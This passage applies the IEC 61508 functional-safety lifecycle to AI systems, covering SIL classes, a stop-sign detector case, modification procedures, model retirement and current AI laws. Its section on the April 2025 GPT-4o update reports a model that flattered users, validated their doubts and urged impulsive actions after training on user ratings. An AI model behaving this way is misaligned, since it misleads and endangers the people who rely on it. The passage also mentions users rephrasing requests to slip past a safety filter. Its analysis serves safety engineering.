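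Braband and Schäbe also considered relying on operating experience. By their figures, SIL 4 would require 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single device. They concluded that an assessor would have to examine the model itself, so its maker would have to disclose it. In a 2025 draft, the IEC kept its position that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified.

### Replacing SIL rules with an argument

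Adler and Klaes, who worked on the German project ExamAI, considered adding AI techniques to the standard's tables, so that each SIL would call for certain measures. They rejected the idea because the standard never states how effective its existing software measures are, so nobody could show that a new measure for AI was as effective as the existing ones for the same SIL.

They proposed instead that the developer make an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe", to evidence and stated assumptions. The developer would first show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job, then limit the consequences of the model's errors, and finally argue that the probability of error is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a target.

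Experts at a project workshop raised several problems with assurance cases. Two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same argument, suppliers might not want to reveal their designs, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science. Checklists can also be faster and cheaper. An assurance case does not supply the missing failure rate either, because someone still has to justify a target for its final claim.

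The idea has nevertheless gained support. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), says that alternative safety arguments will have to close the gap between AI methods and conventional standards. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, combines such an argument with a lifecycle adapted to machine learning.

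### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies that specification to a stop-sign detector. Engineers first use the existing car standards to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable for the vehicle, then derive the detector's requirements from that. Within 80 metres of a sign, the detector must detect it in 95% of video frames. It must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and avoid reporting signs that do not exist.

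The developers then express these requirements in a form they can use in training. The detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. It must maintain that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

These conditions lead to requirements for the data, such as that it include samples of every viable combination. The stated levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset. The developers found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. Because the photographs came from Germany and the car was meant for Britain, they also removed signs that British roads do not use.

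The developers train many candidate models, starting from a network built for an autonomous truck. They keep those that meet the requirements on internal test data, then choose the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development prepare a separate verification set with hard cases, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. The chosen model maintains the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. The developers must report such limits to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then add protection.

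The sequence closely follows IEC 61508, except that the data become part of the design, with their own requirements and checks. It also shows how a requirement can lose its original meaning when engineers translate it into a performance target. If errors in separate frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign in three particular frames would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But a branch in front of a sign can affect every frame. A detector that missed one sign in 20 completely, and found the others in every frame, could still meet the 95% requirement. The engineers would need a separate limit on how many signs the detector misses completely.

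### Software technology classes and the third edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains very little about AI. One table lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe point out that this entry concerns AI that responds to faults in a control system, not AI that performs the system's normal function.

The ISO/IEC report introduced a broader scheme, which the third edition of IEC 61508 adopts. It grades AI techniques by how far functional-safety methods can deal with them:

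- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technique with existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary safety properties.
- **Class III:** engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

In its draft of Part 1, IEC applies the standard to class I software, and to class II only with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a new specification for AI in functional safety. The draft provides no route for class III. The scope of the draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear because IEC applies the standard to class I but names classes II and III without stating what applies to them. Neither part contains detailed rules for training a model, and both refer to outside guidance.

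A note in Part 1 allows SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for a model whose own behaviour has no SIL.

Voting on Part 1 of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still lists it as in development. *Standards Development*, a web page by the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The 2010 edition remains current until then. TS 22440 is also unfinished, and the comment period on a committee draft of its worked examples closed only in April 2026.

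### Which class a large language model falls in

The classes depend on the application as well as the technique, so the same model could fall into different classes in different products. A large language model does not fit class I in any safety function, because engineers cannot trace its behaviour to a specification in the way IEC 61508 calls for.

Class II is plausible for a narrow task. Suppose a plant uses a language model with fixed parameters to sort maintenance reports into five levels of urgency, and ordinary code treats any unexpected output as the highest level. The engineers can define the task, collect labelled reports from the plant and measure the errors, much as Hawkins's developers did with road signs. They would still need to justify the failure rate, and they might find that conventional software could do the job.

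An open-ended chatbot currently belongs in class III because the available methods can find faults in it but cannot show that few remain. Its developers cannot list the demands it will face, and many questions have no agreed answer to test against.

The pharmacy's filter is harder to classify. Its task is narrow, but users can rephrase a request until the filter misses it, so a failure rate measured on ordinary messages would not apply to users who do this. If the filter is a language model, class III is the more cautious choice, and the pharmacy could not then use the third edition to claim a SIL for it. The pharmacy could still seek a SIL for the dose limit, which is ordinary code.

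## Applying the lifecycle to deployment, updates and retirement

A chatbot in class III cannot earn a SIL, but its developer and the businesses that use it could still follow the last phases of the lifecycle, which begin when a system goes into use. Conventional control systems often go wrong at this stage. *Out of control* (2003), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, changes after commissioning were the main cause of 20% of them, and operation and maintenance of another 15%. The sample is small and dates from 1995, but developers change AI models much more often than plant owners change their controllers.

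### Validation and records

Validation takes place where people will use the system. For the pharmacy chatbot described earlier, engineers would test the model, the filter and the dose limit together, with the pharmacy's own prescription records and staff. They would also check that a pharmacist knows what to do when the dose limit blocks an order.

Once the system is running, IEC's 1997 draft requires a dated record of every demand on a safety function, including its cause and how the function performed. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) also requires the operator to analyse every discrepancy between expected and actual behaviour, including false alarms that shut down the plant. Staff use these records to recalculate the failure rates at regular intervals, as Lundteigen describes, and compare them with the design assumptions.

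The pharmacy could use the same comparison. Suppose its engineers expected the chatbot to attempt 10 excessive orders a month, and the dose limit fails to block one in 1,000. Of the 120 attempts a year, 120 × 0.001 = 0.12 would get through, or about one every eight years. If a new version of the model attempts 200 a month, 2.4 a year would get through, even though the dose limit is unchanged. The pharmacy could anticipate this increase only if it counted the blocked orders.

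Bad advice is harder to count because a wrong answer about a medicine sets off no alarm, and the customer may never connect it with a later illness. The pharmacy's records would therefore miss many of the failures that matter most.

### The modification procedure

Under the 1997 draft, a change to a system in service goes through these steps:

1. Someone submits an authorised request that states the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect.
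2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. It covers safety during the change as well as afterwards, and the effect of any other changes under way at the same time.
3. The organisation authorises or refuses the change on the basis of that analysis.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the work returns to an appropriate earlier phase, and the team carries out all the later phases again. IEC 61511 specifies the first phase affected.
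5. The team records the request, the analysis and the new test results.

Lundteigen describes the main aim as finding any reason not to make the change. Even a new setpoint, the value at which a safety function acts, may require engineers to revise the hazard analysis. IEC 61511 calls for tests that the change works and has not harmed the unchanged parts. The organisation should also inform and train the people affected. The 61508 Association's software checklist (2023) adds that master copies of released software and its documentation must be kept throughout the software's operating life. Returning to an earlier version requires these copies.

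### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

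OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

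The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of real users. The safety evaluations that OpenAI runs before such a test mostly concern harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No release test measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, without naming a person or committee.

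The IEC procedure would probably have helped most at the modification request. Anyone proposing to reward the model for pleasing users would have had to list the hazards, and sycophancy was already a known one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. A verification team that compared the Model Spec with the release tests would have found that no test covered this requirement.

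The rule about simultaneous changes fits this failure closely, but following it might have helped less than that fit suggests. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, and because engineers cannot work out a trained model's behaviour from its reward signals, they would still have needed a test for sycophancy.

The hazard analysis was also out of date. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. IEC lists a change in how people use the equipment as a reason for a modification request, so OpenAI would have had grounds to reopen the analysis before anyone proposed the update.

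An independent assessor might have asked why OpenAI gave the testers' unease so little weight. Where a failure could kill several people, the 1997 draft highly recommends an assessor from an independent department, or from an independent organisation if the design is especially novel or complex. But the assessor would have seen the same favourable results as OpenAI, and might also have approved the launch.

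Other steps could not have caught the problem. Retraining may alter any of a model's behaviour, so nobody can test the unchanged parts separately. Comparing failure rates with the design assumptions works only after release. A small trial can also miss rare harm. If an update encouraged a dangerous decision in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations would contain about one example, which someone would have to recognise. The same rate across 500 million conversations would produce 50,000 examples. OpenAI took about a day to release the update to everyone and two more to see the problem, so a slower release would have exposed fewer people.

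Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These measures bring OpenAI closer to the IEC procedure, but it did not say who would have authority to refuse a launch.

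### Frequent updates and divided responsibility

The IEC 61508 procedure suits systems that change rarely. Railway companies update safety software only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Under that procedure, each would have needed new evidence, because a change can invalidate earlier trials.

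Customers change models too. If the pharmacy fine-tunes a model on its product leaflets, that is a modification and needs an impact analysis, but the pharmacy probably has neither the original training data nor the developer's tests. When a developer updates a model that it hosts, the pharmacy's system changes without the pharmacy asking. To follow the IEC procedure, the pharmacy would need a contract that gives it a fixed version, notice of changes and time to test the replacement.

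The lifecycle also covers a developer's internal use of a model before release. IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment before the hazards are present. For a model that can write and run code, that may mean before anyone connects it to the company's systems. At this stage the developer is also the deployer, and no customer can demand evidence.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) divide safety work into upstream safety, the developer's work on a general model's capabilities and safeguards, and downstream safety, the assessment of a particular system where people use it. They propose a joint, modular assurance case. The developer's argument about the general model would support an argument about the model as adapted to one purpose, which would in turn support an argument about the whole system.

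For this to work, upstream tests have to produce something that downstream engineers can use. McDermid and colleagues suggest "deviation classes", general ways a model can go wrong, which engineers would use as prompts in a hazard study. One class is a mismatch between the training data and the place where the model is used. Engineers moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ in meaning, or in size, which affects how far away the car can detect them. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is speculative, and they report no trial of it.

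They would divide regulation similarly. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would oversee AI that plans ships' voyages. A national AI regulator would advise such agencies and deal with risks that cross sectors, such as a simultaneous failure of the booking systems for every form of transport.

A modular case makes it clearer who is responsible for which evidence, but it does not reduce the work after an update. When the developer changes the general model, every business that relied on the old module must recheck its own argument. McDermid and colleagues consider manual safety analysis intractable at this scale and pace, and call for much of it to be automated.

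### Continuous assurance

Zeller and colleagues at Siemens proposed an early process of this kind for driverless trains. Engineers would test a new model alone, then in a simulated train, then with the real hardware. Next it would run on a test track in "shadow mode", processing real sensor data without controlling the train. The train would enter service only after further tests with the model in control and an independent safety assessment. Monitoring in service would detect unfamiliar situations, put the train into a safe state if necessary, and supply data for the next version.

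The paper outlines the process but does not test it. It does not specify what the monitors should measure or how an assessor could reuse earlier results after a change, which is the main obstacle to frequent updates. OpenAI could have used a form of shadow mode by generating the new model's answers to real questions without showing them to users. This would have protected users during the test, but someone would still have had to check the answers for flattery.

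*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao's paper for the AAAI-26 conference, addresses the reuse of evidence. Each safety claim becomes a machine-readable record with a measure, a result and the test conditions. A cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, ties the record to one exact version of the data or model. When a developer changes a component, software finds everything that depends on it, repeats only the affected checks, and blocks the release if the results break a written policy. This process is close to an automated impact analysis.

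Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The first 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 0.95, and the developer adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates a new accuracy of

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

An average like this can hide a hazard. If the new documents contained all the information on children's doses, parents asking about doses would depend on documents with an accuracy of 0.80.

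Later in the example, monitoring of 1,000 answers shows that the factual error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert at 3% and an automatic return to the previous version above 4%. But Zhao attributes the rise to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. An older version would probably do no better on those topics. A sample of 1,000 answers would also miss most rare dangers.

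All these figures are illustrative, and Zhao reports no measured trial. A fully automatic check would also have approved the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to put in the policy. For such cases, Zhao suggests an extension that also requires an expert's signed approval for release. That could have let the uneasy testers at OpenAI stop the launch.

### Retiring a model

Before decommissioning, IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis and a plan for shutting down the safety systems. The analysis must cover neighbouring equipment that may depend on them.

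Zeller and colleagues leave decommissioning out of their process because they think machine learning requires no change to it. That is reasonable for a train, whose operator controls every copy of the model. A developer that hosts a model for thousands of businesses can also switch it off, but doing so affects those businesses, much as decommissioning a system can affect neighbouring equipment. A pharmacy that has to replace its model at short notice may not have time to check that its filter works with the new one. A good retirement plan would therefore give customers notice and keep the safeguards and monitoring running until the last customer has left.

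Developers cannot recall a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, once they are published. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and its weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). In the 12 days between, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model completely. Now it can stop hosting the model and publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete other people's copies or make their owners install the correction. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made the same point about GPT-4o, which OpenAI could not have rolled back if its weights had been public.

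Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is published, so its developer has to do the impact analysis for retirement beforehand and rely mainly on what it builds into the model. Moonshot, for example, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which left most of the ability in place. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

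Published weights have one advantage for a careful deployer such as the pharmacy, which could keep a copy, validate that exact version and use it for years without the developer changing or withdrawing it. But the pharmacy would then be responsible for finding and correcting the model's faults.

### What laws and developers' frameworks cover

Current laws cover parts of these phases, mostly for severe risks from the largest developers. In the European Union, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess severe risks throughout a model's life, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. They must update their report on the model if the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold. If the risks become unacceptable,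 signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. Developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

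New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Of the state duties, these audits are the most similar to IEC 61511's periodic independent assessments.

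| Phase | What the laws and the EU code cover | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Validation in the place of use | Assessment of severe risks from the model | Tests of each customer's system |
| Operation | Incident reports and, in the EU code, monitoring after release | Records of ordinary failures and of demands on safeguards |
| Modification | New or updated reports after major changes | Impact analysis and authorisation for routine updates |
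| Decommissioning | In the EU code, withdrawal or recall if risks become unacceptable | Planned retirement, and what to do about copies of published weights |

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the GPT-4o problem, because flattery does not fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may apply to particular products built on the model.

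OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar emphasis. The April 2025 version tracks severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI still uses these grades. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that its tests supported a "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

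The framework covers some hazard analysis, the authorisation of a release and, at the highest grade, use before release. It covers modification and retirement in much less detail. It applies to incremental updates mainly when they significantly increase the model's capabilities, so it would not have covered the change in GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. IEC 61508 would not allow a plant owner to lengthen the interval between proof tests because a competitor had done so.
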